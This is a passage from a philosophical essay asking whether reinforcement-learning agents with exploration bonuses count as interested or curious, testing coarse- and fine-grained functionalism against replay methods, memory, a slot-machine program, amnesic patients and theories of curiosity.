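Many agents keep a store of past experiences and train on them repeatedly. The simplest kind of replay picks experiences at random. *Prioritized Experience Replay*, by Schaul and colleagues (2015), instead picks them with probability

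chance of replay = pᵃ / Σ pᵃ

where p is an experience's priority, the sum runs over everything in the store, and a controls how much priorities matter. With two experiences whose priorities are 0.4 and 0.1, setting a to 1 means the program replays the first 80% of the time. Setting it to 0 makes the two equally likely.

Prioritized replay repeats an experience more often when the error in the agent's value estimate is larger, whether the outcome was better or worse than estimated. It outperformed random replay on 41 of 49 Atari games. The agent had no world model, so prioritized replay improved its memory for what to do.

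Curious Replay, which Kauvar and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the idea to world models. Its priority has roughly the form

priority = c × bᵛ + (prediction error)ᵃ

where v is the number of times the program has already replayed the experience, c and a are positive constants, and b is between 0 and 1. The first term favors new experiences and shrinks with each replay. The second favors whatever the world model still predicts badly, including things that have recently changed.

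Suppose the robot has opened each drawer once and the program now replays ten experiences, using only the errors as priorities, 0.4 for the left drawer and 0.1 for the right. If those priorities stay fixed, it will replay the left drawer about eight times and the right one twice. Each replay removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the left drawer's error falls by 57% and the right one's by 19%. With random replay, both would fall by about 41%. The robot now remembers the more surprising drawer better than it would with random replay, without opening it again.

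Kauvar and colleagues added Curious Replay to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a world model and trains its policy on imagined experience. The agent's average score on Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, rose from 14.5 to 19.4. The agent did about as well as before on a set of simulated robot-control tasks. These scores are only indirect evidence about memory, because an agent can remember a lot and still play badly.

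Curious Replay uses the same kind of signal as a surprise bonus, but the signal determines what the program replays and need not be part of the reward. If the designer set the bonus weight to zero, the program would still replay the left drawer more often. If the designer instead kept the bonus and made replay random, the robot would still prefer to open the left drawer but would no longer remember it better after equal exposure. By the test for realizers, the replay method fills this role rather than the bonus.

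Prioritized replay can involve the bonus more directly. If the agent's reward includes a bonus, an unexpectedly large one creates an error in the value estimate, which raises the priority of that experience. If the world model also trained on these prioritized experiences, the bonus would affect how well the model learned what was in the drawer. But the effect would fade once the agent expected the bonus, even if the world model still had more to learn.

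### Forgetting

The students in 2009 had to remember the answers through at least 11 days of learning other things. Neural networks are bad at this, since new training can overwrite old learning. Engineers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

Suppose a simple world model uses a single weight to predict the brightness of two rooms. It has learned perfectly that the first room has a brightness of 1. The robot then spends 22 steps in the second room, which has a brightness of 0. If each step reduces the weight by 10%, it ends up at about 0.1, and the model has almost completely forgotten the first room. The bonus the robot received while learning about the first room doesn't affect this calculation, so a bonus of 100 would have protected the memory no better than a bonus of 0.1.

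A surprise bonus that returns after forgetting can repair a memory only after it has weakened. A learning-progress bonus could discourage the forgetting itself if the program measured progress over everything the agent has seen. If the error falls by 0.5 in a new corridor and rises by 0.5 in an old one, total progress is zero, so the agent gets no reward for learning the new corridor while forgetting the old one. The more common bonus, which measures progress only on the current observation, would reward the agent in this case. Adding up absolute changes in error would be worse still, because it would count the forgetting as progress too.

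Even the broader bonus would only discourage the agent from going where it was likely to forget. Other methods protect the memory itself. Replay mixes old experiences with new ones. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, estimates which weights mattered most for earlier tasks and makes them harder to change. Neither needs an exploration bonus. A replay store of limited size that discards its oldest experiences first keeps interesting experiences no longer than uninteresting ones.

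### Verdicts and a possible repair

In a standard agent, none of the three bonuses makes the world model retain one observation better than another that appeared equally often. The trivia experiments measured that effect in people, so none of the bonuses fills the role of strengthening memory. If we also count the benefits of extra visits, the bonuses differ in how well they fill it.

A surprise bonus partly fills this role in predictable surroundings, but not where noise attracts the agent. It also matches the human evidence poorly, because in Sobczak and colleagues' experiments curiosity improved recall but surprise had no overall effect.

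An information-gain bonus directs extra visits better, so on this broader reading it partly fills interest's role in strengthening memory. The bonus measures how much the agent's beliefs changed, so a high bonus always accompanies learning. But the program computes the bonus after the beliefs have changed, and the bonus does nothing to make the change last.

On the broader reading, a learning-progress bonus also partly fills the role if its measure of progress ignores noise. The version that measures progress over everything the agent has seen comes closest to giving the agent a reason to keep what it knows.

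A designer could fill the role more directly by letting the bonus control how much the world model learns from each observation:

learning step = ordinary step × (1 + k × recent bonus)

With an ordinary step of 0.1, a recent bonus of 0.8 and k set to 1, the model would move 18% of the way toward the observation instead of 10%. If the "recent bonus" included the agent's expected bonus, the effect could begin before the answer arrived, as the dopamine proposal suggests. If the recent bonus took a few seconds to fade, the model would also learn more from unrelated things seen at the same time. The designer could also keep high-bonus experiences in the replay store for longer, which would reduce forgetting.

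An experimenter could test the change by giving two such agents the same recorded observations, with the bonuses swapped between drawers for one of them. After training both agents on something else, the experimenter would have each world model predict what is in the drawers. If the swap changed which drawer an agent remembered better, the bonus would be strengthening memory. The choice of bonus would still matter, because larger steps also overwrite more of what the network has already learned, and an agent with a surprise bonus would take its largest steps in front of a noisy TV.

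## Whether coarse-grained functionalism licenses attributing interest

An agent with an exploration bonus does some of what an interested person does, and a functionalist has to decide whether that is enough to call the agent interested. The table lists the verdicts for agents that are still learning. The information-gain verdicts apply to bonuses for information about lasting parameters, and the learning-progress verdicts apply to measures that ignore noise.

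| Role of interest | Surprise | Information gain | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the agent to things | Partly filled | Partly filled | Partly filled |
| Keeping it at a difficult task | Partly filled | Partly filled | Partly filled |
| Fading with mastery | Partly filled | Filled for particular items | Filled for particular items |
| Directing attention | Partly filled for gaze, mostly another component for inner selection | The same | The same |
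| Strengthening memory | Unfilled | Unfilled | Unfilled |

Both "filled" verdicts are provisional. If extra visits count as strengthening memory, each bonus partly fills the last role too, although a surprise bonus does so only in predictable surroundings.

A functionalist who defines mental states by a few broad causes and effects could use these verdicts in the following argument:

1. Interest is any state that plays enough of a certain broad role. New and comprehensible things tend to cause it, it leads to approach, persistence, attention and better memory, and mastery tends to end it.
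2. An agent with an exploration bonus contains a state that plays enough of this role.
3. So the agent is sometimes interested.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

### One state or several

Premise 2 requires a single state that plays the role. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, defined a mental state as whatever occupies a certain causal role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his method, which builds on a technique of Frank Ramsey's. Take the generalizations about a mental state, join them with "and", and replace the name of the state with a variable. For interest, the result is roughly:

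There is a state that new, comprehensible things tend to cause and mastery tends to end, and that tends to cause approach and persistence, direct attention, and strengthen memory.

A full version of the definition would have more variables for related states, such as beliefs and desires. Because the same x appears in every clause, an agent doesn't satisfy the definition if five separate parts each produce one effect. The bonus and the value estimates it trains can reasonably count as one x, since together they lead the agent to things, keep it there and move its camera. A replay method that strengthens memory is a separate part, so adding one would improve the agent's memory without making the bonus any more like interest.

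But x could be prediction error rather than the bonus. Suppose an agent has a surprise bonus and also uses Curious Replay, which repeats experiences that the world model predicts badly. Prediction error then causes both the reward that leads the agent to unfamiliar things and the extra replay of those experiences, and it shrinks as the world model improves. That makes it a better candidate for x than the bonus, and this agent would come closer to being interested than the table suggests. However, nobody has tested whether prediction error produces all five effects in one agent. A noisy TV would also keep attracting such an agent and might take up much of its replay.

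### How much is enough

Few states play a role perfectly. Lewis allowed for this by suggesting that a definition could require only most of the generalizations about a state to be true. With five effects, "most" means at least three, and 16 combinations qualify.

Lewis also allowed for unusual individuals. His later paper *Reduction of Mind* gives the example of a resolute deceiver, who always behaves as if his mental states were different from what they are. The deceiver still has beliefs, though they don't guide his behavior in the usual way. Lewis explains pain in unusual individuals in terms of populations. A state is pain for a population if it plays the pain role in nearly all of its members, so an unusual member can be in pain even when the state lacks its usual effects in him.

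This explains why Henry Molaison could be interested in a magazine that he wouldn't remember the next day. He belonged to a population in which interest usually strengthens memory. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an agent with an exploration bonus, because the bonus doesn't strengthen memory in standard agents of that kind. The agent is typical of its population, so it can count as interested only if the bonus's typical effects are close enough to the role of interest.

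How close it has to be is less clear. Frank Jackson and David Braddon-Mitchell, two philosophers who follow Lewis, compare mental states to pens. A pen usually has ink and a nib and fits in the hand. It can lack any one of these features and still be a pen if it has enough of the others, and "enough" may be vague.

This point is easy to misuse, as Wadham shows in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*. Suppose someone claims that a drumstick is a pen. It can't write, but neither can a pen that has run out of ink. It doesn't look like a pen, but some pens don't either. The claimant can answer every objection this way, but the drumstick still isn't a pen, because it lacks too many of a pen's features at once.

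Molaison's case shows that a person can be interested without forming a lasting memory. A person whose eyes are paralyzed can be interested without looking toward anything, and someone whose boss calls her away can be interested without persisting. So none of these three effects is necessary for interest, but it doesn't follow that something lacking all three could be interested.

The effects also needn't count equally. Approach and fading might deserve more weight because they distinguish interest from other states. Fear also directs attention, and wages keep people at difficult tasks, but neither typically draws people to things they don't yet understand and stops doing so once they understand them. However, someone who accepts Silvia's view that the benefits of interest come later, in knowledge and skill, might give more weight to memory. Weighting by distinctiveness supports attributing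 interest to the agent, while weighting by long-term benefit does so only if ordinary learning is enough to count as the memory effect.

The next table shows whether an agent with an exploration bonus would count as interested under three definitions. Each definition has a lenient version, in which partly filling a role is enough, and a strict version, which requires filling it fully.

| The definition requires | Lenient version | Strict version |
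|---|---|---|
| Approach and fading | Yes, with any of the three bonuses | No |
| Any three of the five | Yes, with any of the three bonuses | No |
| All five | No, because of memory | No |

How a definition treats partial success matters more than how many effects it requires. Under the strict version, information gain and learning progress each fill only one role and surprise fills none, so even the two-effect definition excludes all three.

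Two changes to the conditions would alter the table. The first is leaving relevance out of the coarse definition. People approach things partly because those things matter to them, which is the main reason information gain and the better measures of learning progress only partly fill the approach role. Without relevance, these two bonuses fill both the approach and fading roles, and the top right answer becomes yes for them. The second change is counting extra visits as strengthening memory, which makes the answer for all five effects yes in the lenient version. A coarse functionalist can therefore attribute interest to the agent in several ways, but each depends on choosing the conditions generously, and she needs a reason for that choice other than wanting to include the agent.

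### Martians

The usual reason for coarse-grained functionalism is that a detailed definition would exclude creatures that seem to have minds. The philosopher Mark Sprevak called this the Martian intuition in 2009. In the passage that Wheeler (2015) quotes in *A Tale of Two Dilemmas*, a Martian could be in pain even if its pain faded at a different rate from ours, it learned and reacted at different speeds, and its memory and perception were related differently. By the same reasoning, an agent whose value estimate for a mastered corridor takes 22 visits to fade could still have been interested in the corridor, although a person would have lost interest much sooner.

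The comparison favors the agent a little too much. The imagined Martian already has a mind, with beliefs and desires, and differs from us in the details. An agent with an exploration bonus also differs in the details, but it is doubtful whether it has most of the other states. The Martian intuition shows that the exact rate of fading shouldn't matter, but not how many of the other states an agent can do without.

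Sprevak used the intuition to argue against functionalism. Suppose a desktop computer contains a program that calculates Mayan calendar dates five thousand years ahead, and the computer's owner has never used or heard of the program. If a Martian had an equivalent program in its head, a functionalist with sufficiently coarse criteria would have to count it as part of the Martian's mind. If location doesn't matter, the desktop program is also part of its owner's mind, which is absurd.

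Wheeler answers that the program isn't part of anyone's mind in either case, because it isn't integrated with the owner's or the Martian's other mental states. Some things inside heads aren't mental, such as the cells that hold neurons in place and supply them with oxygen. *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* replies instead that Martians could have psychological states of their own without having human beliefs.

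### A program for choosing slot machines

A definition that is too coarse includes things that have no mind. Philosophers call this the problem of liberality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Ned Block's example of the economy of Bolivia, which might happen to have states with the right causes and effects. Block argues in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists can avoid liberality only by becoming chauvinistic, or excluding creatures merely because they differ from us.

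A simpler test case is a program that chooses among slot machines. It keeps two numbers for each machine, the average payout and the number of tries n. Before each turn it calculates

score = average payout + β/√n

and picks the machine with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for machines it has rarely tried.

Suppose β is 1. Machine A has paid an average of 0.5 over 100 tries, so its score is 0.5 + 0.1, or 0.6. Machine B has paid an average of 0.3 over four tries, so its score is 0.3 + 0.5, or 0.8. The program picks B. If B's average stays at 0.3, B's score drops below A's after eight more tries, and the program goes back to A.

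In about ten lines, a programmer could write a program that approaches an unfamiliar machine, B, stays with it for eight tries although another machine has been paying better, and leaves once B is familiar. If approach that fades with familiarity is enough for interest, the program was interested in B.

The programmer could meet the objection that β/√n is a novelty bonus, which ignores how much there is to learn, by replacing it with the expected gain in information about each machine's chance of paying out. For a machine that either pays or doesn't, calculating this requires only the numbers of wins and tries, so the program would hardly be longer. The program would then have one of the two bonuses that fill the fading role.

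A coarse functionalist could consistently accept that the slot-machine program is interested in a very minimal way, but calling the maze agent interested would then attribute no more to it than to ten lines of code. She could instead borrow Wheeler's requirement that a state be integrated with other mental states. The maze agent meets this requirement better than the program does, because its world model, value estimates and policy all affect one another over time. But the program's two numbers also work together, so she would have to specify how much integration is enough and which other states are necessary, and these details would make her definition less coarse.

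### A convenient label or a real kind

Another objection is that the maze agent and a person may have nothing important in common even if both satisfy a coarse definition. This objection comes from the debate over an example that the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave in 1998. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes addresses in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so its entries can be among his beliefs. They added that a concept of belief wide enough to include Otto's would be closer to a natural kind, meaning a category that is useful in scientific explanation.

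Rupert (2013) replies in *Memory, Natural Kinds, and Cognitive Extension* that notebooks don't have memory if we define it by the detailed properties that psychologists study. If we define memory coarsely enough to include notebooks, he argues, it no longer explains anything.

Rupert's example of a detailed property is the generation effect. People learn pairs of words better if they make up their own connections between them. Someone trying to remember "dog" and "bicycle" would do better after inventing a sentence about a dog chasing a bicycle than after reading somebody else's. Some ways of using a notebook wouldn't produce this effect, because a sentence on the page is equally easy to read whoever thought of it. Others might, but Rupert argues that the effect would then be an accident of how the person used the notebook.

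We could define memory coarsely as storing information and retrieving it when relevant. Rupert thinks this may be a useful label, like "Bell Labs research", which covers everything that came out of Bell Labs without implying that the inventions had anything deeper in common. Instances of a real kind must also resemble one another in the mechanisms that explain their behavior. Scientists discover whether they do by starting with a model of one case and adjusting it to cover others, perhaps by adding a term or changing a parameter's value. If the model can't be adjusted to cover a new case, that case belongs to a different kind.

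By this standard, Rupert doubts that even human memory is a single kind, because different memory systems work so differently. He reports finding nobody at an enormous 2011 conference on memory who was presenting research on memory in general. He is also willing to deny that Martians remember, if mechanisms quite unlike ours produce their behavior and no adjusted version of our models covers them. He thinks the intuition that they do remember shows only that using the same word would be convenient.

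Much the same dilemma applies to interest. If we define interest by the details of human psychology, a bonus won't match it, because curiosity can draw people's eyes to an empty box before an answer appears, and no standard bonus reproduces this. If we define it as being drawn to new things until they become familiar, the slot-machine program has it too. Even when applied to people, "interest" may be only a label, since Dukes and colleagues found signs of several types and Murayama and colleagues consider it an everyday concept without a scientific definition.

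### Wheeler's reply

Wheeler rejects both sides of the dilemma. Against the fine-grained side, he describes a neural network that solves problems in logic or mathematics by reading and writing symbols on paper. Classical cognitive psychology explains these abilities by structured symbols and rules for manipulating them. These are detailed properties of human thought, and in Wheeler's example some of the symbols are outside the head.

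On the coarse-grained side, he argues that systems of this type form a broader kind, which he calls physical symbol systems. One may do logic and another produce language, but both manipulate structured symbols according to rules. The explanations of these systems therefore overlap in the way Rupert requires.

Wheeler also argues that details such as the generation effect aren't essential to memory. If psychologists met someone who stored and retrieved information but didn't show the effect, they would still say she had a memory. Rupert isn't sure they would, and says that even if they did, this would be evidence about their choice of words.

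The reply shows that a coarse kind can still be real, provided its members share a mechanism. Wheeler doesn't show that his symbol systems will overlap enough, saying only that they "presumably" will, but his strategy seems sound. It still leaves the adjustment test in place, so applying the strategy to interest requires finding a mechanism that people and agents share.

### Applying the adjustment test

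The best candidate is the model that Ten and colleagues fitted to people's choices among the families of monsters, which gives one weight to percent correct and another to learning progress. Setting the weight on percent correct to 0 gives an agent that explores only for learning progress. We can replace the share of correct guesses with a prediction error if the agent predicts images instead of guessing which food a monster likes. These are small adjustments of the kind Rupert has in mind. The hide-and-seek experiments extend the model from choosing something to leaving it, because the students became more likely to switch characters as their progress fell. One family of models therefore covers some of the behavior of both people and agents with a learning-progress bonus.

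The overlap explains only a little of the human behavior, however, because the average weight on learning progress was close to zero. Rupert requires the shared property to help explain how ordinary people behave, so the overlap meets this requirement only weakly. Sharing a term for progress would not, by itself, make people and agents very similar.

The model also omits attention and memory. It could be extended with the possible repair for memory, in which the bonus enlarges the learning step and k sets the size of the effect. This version describes a standard agent when k is zero, and might describe a person who remembers interesting answers better when k is above zero. The test allows added terms, but nobody has fitted this version to people, and a term that can be set to zero makes the test too easy to pass. We could combine a model of memory with a model of the tides in the same way,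 by adding a switch that turns one of them off. The test is informative only if the parts that people and agents share are active in both.

The slot-machine program also passes the test, at least as a model of choice. The monster game is much like choosing among four slot machines, with a correct guess as the payout. In the program, average payout replaces percent correct, and the bonus for rarely tried machines replaces learning progress. The adjustment test therefore doesn't remove the problem of liberality. It suggests that people, maze agents and the slot-machine program may all belong to a real kind, which could be called choice guided by expected learning. This kind is narrower than interest because it leaves out most of what interest does after a person has chosen something.

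A functionalist who relies on common sense might not be troubled by this, because she can say that "interest" is an everyday word, like "pen", that can apply to things with different mechanisms. Rupert's dilemma is about scientific kinds, so it doesn't refute her. But the word would then support fewer predictions. A teacher who knows that a student is interested in a passage can expect her to remember it better than a dull one. An engineer who knows that an agent received a large bonus in a room can expect it to return, but can't expect its world model to retain that room better than another it has seen equally often.

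### Commitments for a curious agent

*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) proposes technical requirements for using the word "curiosity" instead of relying on everyday usage. Researchers would reserve the word for systems that meet four commitments, plus a fifth if the system is open-ended.

| Commitment | What the system must do | Does an agent with a bonus meet it during training? |
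|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how the environment responds to its actions | Yes, if it has a world model |
| Update from interaction | Improve these predictions from what it is observing now | Yes, where there is something to learn |
| Act to learn | Choose actions partly for the improvement it expects | Yes, though less reliably with a surprise bonus |
| Retain the improvement | Keep what it has learned after the observations are gone | Yes, apart from forgetting |
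| Choose what to investigate | Come up with its own targets for prediction | Usually no |

The answers in the last column are easiest to defend for information gain and learning progress. A surprise agent keeps watching static even after its predictions stop improving. Amayuelas and colleagues count prediction error as one possible measure of expected improvement, so they would probably still say that this agent acts to learn, but that is generous in this case. Random Network Distillation is also doubtful, because its bonus comes from predicting the output of a fixed random network, not the effects of an action. Agents that invent their own goals come closest to meeting the fifth commitment. An agent with all its weights frozen may keep its old predictions, but it fails the second commitment unless some form of short-term memory updates them.

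Agents with a bonus can be expected to do well, because the commitments come from the research tradition where these bonuses originated. Schmidhuber co-wrote the paper.

Amayuelas and colleagues argue that current agents built on language models don't meet the first four commitments together. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word from the text so far. Its weights stay fixed while the agent works, so only the text and the way the program samples from the probabilities change. In their example, an agent investigating a new material generates a variety of hypotheses, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its text. A curious agent would instead predict what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, run the most informative experiment, and then revise its hypotheses.

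They find three common mistakes in claims that language-model agents are curious. Some methods reward a model for unusual answers, which measures the variety of its output, not what it has learned about its surroundings. Others store notes or useful pieces of code from earlier attempts, but don't choose actions for what the agent would learn from them. Systems for scientific discovery can do impressive research, but people still set the problem and the measure of success, so these systems don't meet the fifth commitment.

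The most serious objection to Amayuelas and colleagues' view is that a language model can learn in context, so its predictions may improve as the agent's observations accumulate. They concede that this could satisfy the first two commitments, but reply that the agent still doesn't choose actions for the improvement they would bring, and that the improvement disappears when the observations no longer fit in the model's context window. They acknowledge that an agent that saves good notes could avoid the second problem. The first is harder to judge from the outside. When a coding agent runs a test that helps it find a bug, its designers may not know whether it ran the test because the result would be informative or because programmers usually run tests at that point.

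For systems whose internal workings are hard to inspect, they therefore propose behavioral tests. They say that a system that hasn't taken these tests may still be curious, but its curiosity hasn't been demonstrated. To test whether an agent acts to learn, an experimenter would offer it actions of about equal value for the task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. The preference should disappear when the experimenter removes the signal that rewards learning. This test resembles comparing agents with and without a bonus, but it is difficult to apply to a language model, which may have no separate signal to remove.

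Amayuelas and colleagues also describe systems that come closer. WorldLLM, for example, keeps hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment responds and revises them as it observes more, without changing the language model's weights. Its actions depend on a reward for learning about the environment. Prediction error worked best as that reward, while learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. Amayuelas and colleagues say WorldLLM shows all four of the basic commitments, but people specified the range of hypotheses it could consider.

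The slot-machine program with an information-gain bonus seems to meet the same four. It predicts each machine's payout, improves the prediction after every try, prefers the less familiar of two machines that have paid equally well, and keeps its tallies. Setting β to zero removes the preference. The commitments therefore set a high standard for learning but don't require the learner to have much of a mind. They also don't require a system to persist through difficulty, focus on part of what it sees, or remember interesting things better than dull ones, so a system could meet all five and still lack several effects that interest has in people.

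## Where finer-grained functionalism says no

The slot-machine program passes so easily because the definitions it meets require only that its choices depend on what there is to learn. A functionalist who thinks this is too weak can add detail to her definition of interest. But any detail that excludes the program may also exclude the maze agent, and perhaps some people and animals. Critics can then accuse her of the chauvinism that Block described. To answer them, she has to show that each detail matters to interest and isn't just a fact about how humans happen to have it.

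### Judging whether something makes sense

In Silvia's account, people have to feel able to understand something before it interests them. A surprise bonus includes no such judgment. A learning-progress bonus measures success after the fact, whereas a person can judge in advance, as when someone in a bookshop opens a book on topology, sees that it is beyond her, and puts it back.

Some agents do make an estimate in advance. Curiosity-Critic, for example, estimates how much of the prediction error is unavoidable. This shows whether something is learnable, but not whether the agent can learn it now, just as the topology book is learnable, but only after a few years of mathematics.

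A value estimate comes closer to meeting the requirement. Suppose an agent with a learning-progress bonus has made good progress on tiled patterns and none on moving text. If it generalizes, it will assign a higher value to a new tiled pattern than to new text, and the difference will reflect its own record of learning. So this agent has the required appraisal if an appraisal is just an evaluation that affects motivation.

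A stricter definition could require the appraisal to separate interest from confusion, as it does in people. The learning-progress agent fails this requirement because its only response to text it can't learn from is a low bonus. But a Martian who calmly ignored whatever she couldn't understand and never felt confused would fail it too, and it would be strange to conclude that nothing had ever interested her. The appraisal requirement excludes surprise agents, but it is hard to make it exclude the better learning-progress agents without also excluding the Martian.

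### Absorbed without remembering

None of the three bonuses makes a standard agent remember an interesting observation better than a dull one, so a definition of interest that requires better memory excludes all three. Henry Molaison, the man with amnesia known to researchers as H.M., is a counterexample to that definition.

Molaison began solving his local newspaper's crosswords at about 15. Skotko, Kensinger and colleagues (2004) report in *Puzzling Thoughts for H.M* that in his seventies he still worked on two or more a day, including difficult ones. That is at least 14 a week, while a comparison group of 16 people of similar age and education averaged about two and a half. Skotko and colleagues call his "sustained interest" noteworthy because crosswords depend so much on current events and fads, which he had hardly been able to learn about since 1953.

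H.M. took crossword clues seriously. *H.M.'s personal crossword puzzles* (Skotko, Rubin and Tupler, 2008) analyzed 277 of his solutions and found that they used appropriate parts of speech and had few spelling errors. Observers sometimes found his answers more convincing than those in the answer key.

Crosswords may have been only a habit left over from before his operation, so an unfamiliar place is a better test of interest. *Observations on Working Psychoanalytically with a Profoundly Amnesic Patient* describes a man, JL, who examined the consulting room on his first visit "with what seemed like an intelligent curiosity". Within five minutes he was repeating things he had already told the analyst. This is only one clinician's impression.

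Another patient, K.C., seems to be evidence for the opposite. *Memory as Social Glue* describes him as an extroverted thrill-seeker until a motorcycle accident in 1981 left him with amnesia. Afterwards he was tranquil and reserved, and rarely started a conversation. But the accident damaged much more than his memory system, including parts of the amygdala and thalamus, and a person can lose the taste for thrills without losing interest in things.

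There is also a theoretical reason to expect amnesia to reduce curiosity somewhat. *How Curiosity Enhances Hippocampus-Dependent Memory* proposes that the hippocampus may use past experience to predict what a place will be like, so that people notice when someone has rearranged the furniture. Without those predictions, a person might notice fewer surprises. Curiosity about a crossword doesn't depend on them, because the empty squares show what is missing. None of these reports includes a measure of curiosity, so they support the claim that people with severe amnesia can be interested, but not that they are as interested as anyone else.

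Whether Molaison was absorbed in a puzzle on a particular afternoon can't depend on whether he retained anything from it, though a defender of the memory requirement might reply that he could still learn a little. Skotko and colleagues concluded that he could acquire new facts, at least temporarily, if he could connect them to something he had known before 1953. For example, one of their clues asked for the childhood disease that the Salk vaccine treats. The vaccine became news after his operation, but he already knew the word "polio".

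If Molaison was interested in crosswords, then interest doesn't have to strengthen memory, and the lack of that effect in an agent can't by itself show that the agent isn't interested. A follower of Lewis will point again to typical humans, in whom interest does strengthen memory. But suppose an illness gave everyone Molaison's amnesia. If the memory effect were necessary, nobody would be interested in crosswords any more, even though everyone who did them would be in the same condition he had been in. Lewis could include earlier generations in the population, but then whether someone is interested today would depend on how other people's memories used to work.

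A better reply is that a definition of interest could require a connection between interest and memory without requiring that memory actually improve. This would include Molaison and exclude a standard agent. If Gruber and colleagues are right about dopamine, Molaison's brain may still have produced the signal that normally strengthens memory, although surgeons had removed most of the hippocampus, where that signal acts. In a standard agent, the bonus has no connection to what the world model retains.

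Requiring this connection isn't chauvinistic, since a Martian or a machine could have it too. But the requirement gives great weight to something that did nothing for Molaison while he was solving his puzzle. Engineers could also meet it with about one line of code that lets the bonus enlarge the world model's learning step, and it is hard to believe that this line alone would make an uninterested agent interested. Poor memory counts against the agent, but only alongside its other failures.

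### Wanting to know and asking a question

The requirements so far have concerned causes and effects. Many philosophers also think that curiosity has content, meaning that it is about something, and that this distinguishes it from a mere tendency to explore. They have written mainly about curiosity, but Carruthers thinks the mechanisms of interest are probably similar.

The traditional view is that curiosity is a desire to know. Someone who wonders what is in a parcel wants to know what is in it, so her desire includes a representation of knowing, which is a state of mind. Loewenstein's information gap has the same form, since it depends on what people want to know.

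In *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, Carruthers objects that the traditional view requires too much of animals, since they would have to represent states of mind to be curious. Young rats in a new maze run up and down the corridors and sniff in the corners, building a map as they go. Monkeys and pigeons give something up to find out whether a reward is coming, even when they can't affect whether it comes. Bumblebees learn to open a puzzle box by watching other bees. But scientists disagree about whether even monkeys can represent states of mind, so a defender of the traditional view has to either deny that these animals are curious or credit them with an ability for which there is no independent evidence.

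Curiosity does aim at knowledge in a weaker sense, because gaining knowledge is its function and brings it to an end. Carruthers compares this to hunger. The function of hunger is to make an animal take in nutrients, but the animal needs only an urge to eat what is in front of it and doesn't have to think about nutrients.

These animals explore for more than food. Nagel describes experiments in which researchers gave octopuses clams and plastic toys. The octopuses touched the clams more when hungry, but explored the toys equally whether hungry or fed. In another experiment, rats that hadn't eaten for a day ignored available food for a while to explore fresh bedding in their cage.

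Dennis Whitcomb, Jane Friedman and, in his earlier work, Carruthers proposed a less demanding content for curiosity, which they treat as a desire-like attitude whose content is a question. Suppose a chimpanzee hears one male threaten another and doesn't know which will win. Her curiosity has the content *who will win*, and it makes her look up and watch. She doesn't need a concept of knowing, but she does need one something like "who". A curious rat would need one like "where", which is harder to have than a representation of a particular place.

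Carruthers now rejects this view, partly because curiosity can fade by degrees, whereas a question seems to be either answered or not. If a visitor asks what is nearby and learns that there is an Adventist church a block away, she has an answer. By that standard, a young rat would have its answer at the first corner, but it goes on exploring and its curiosity declines gradually. A defender can reply that the visitor meant something more specific, such as where she could have lunch, and that this question can be answered to some degree. The rat's question would then have to be something like which landmarks are enough to find one's way around. Carruthers doubts that a rat, let alone a bee, could represent anything so complicated.

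This argument seems weaker if the attitude includes probabilities. Suppose an animal knows there is food in one of four boxes, so its uncertainty is 2 bits. When it finds two boxes empty, its uncertainty falls to 1 bit, but it still faces the same unanswered question of which box has the food. Curiosity could decline with the uncertainty, so the question wouldn't need any extra wording. The argument from animals is harder to answer, because the animal still has to represent the alternatives.

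Carruthers also asks how an animal could weigh a question against other things it cares about. Fear makes an approaching bear seem bad, but it isn't clear what it would mean for the question *what will the bear do* to seem good or bad. The animal might instead weigh how rewarding getting an answer would be. But then it would be representing its own future learning, which the questioning view was supposed to avoid.

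### An urge to investigate

The motoric theory leaves out the question. It starts from a common model of recognition in which groups of neurons compete. Each group represents one possibility and becomes more active as evidence for it accumulates, and the first to reach a threshold wins. If the chimpanzee hears the dominant male threaten an adolescent, the group for "the dominant male will win" reaches the threshold quickly and she loses interest. If she hears his main rival threaten him, the groups for the two possible winners inhibit each other.

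Carruthers proposes that another group of neurons then becomes active and signals ignorance. He bases this on experiments in which people decide as fast as they can whether a string of letters is a word. A model with a separate signal for failed recognition fits their responses well. Without such a signal, the brain would have to wait for every known possibility to time out, but curiosity often starts almost at once.

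The ignorance signal directly produces urges to look, approach, sniff or handle. The brain predicts and evaluates the results of these movements, so investigating seems attractive and the animal can weigh it against danger or effort. Learning weakens the signal, which is rewarding, and the urge declines with it. None of this requires concepts, so the theory can cover bees.

To cover people, the account also has to explain how they become curious about things they can't sniff or handle. Carruthers imagines a parent who is reading a story and says, "What will little-bear do? Let's turn the page and find out." The child learns something rewarding when the page turns, and in time she asks such questions herself. Topics can also become rewarding through experience, and learning about one can make it more attractive, so a person might end up curious about the origins of the universe.

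The table applies the three theories to agents. The middle column assumes that the agent's value estimates generalize to new situations, and the last column assumes that it plans ahead.

| Theory of curiosity | Surprise | Learning progress | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire to know | No | No | Arguably |
| Attitude toward a question | No | No | In part |
| Urge to investigate | In part | Mostly | Mostly |

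The answer at the top right is surprising because the most demanding theory might include a piece of software but exclude a rat. An agent that plans for information gain calculates how much each action would change its own beliefs, and it prefers actions that would change them more. The calculated change represents the agent's own learning and is part of what the agent pursues. Carruthers takes the traditional theory to require a representation such as KNOW or LEARN, but he allows that mental representations come in degrees, so the agent's representation might qualify. A defender of the theory could exclude the software by requiring a general concept of knowledge that also applies to others, but that would probably exclude human infants too.

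The same agent has something like a question. Linguists often treat the meaning of a question as a set of possible answers, and an agent with beliefs about a lamp's bias has such a set, with a probability for each answer. But the agent doesn't stay with one question. It would leave the unread side of the mug if looking out a window would give it more information, so it satisfies the second theory only in part, unless its designer limits the bonus to one question at a time.

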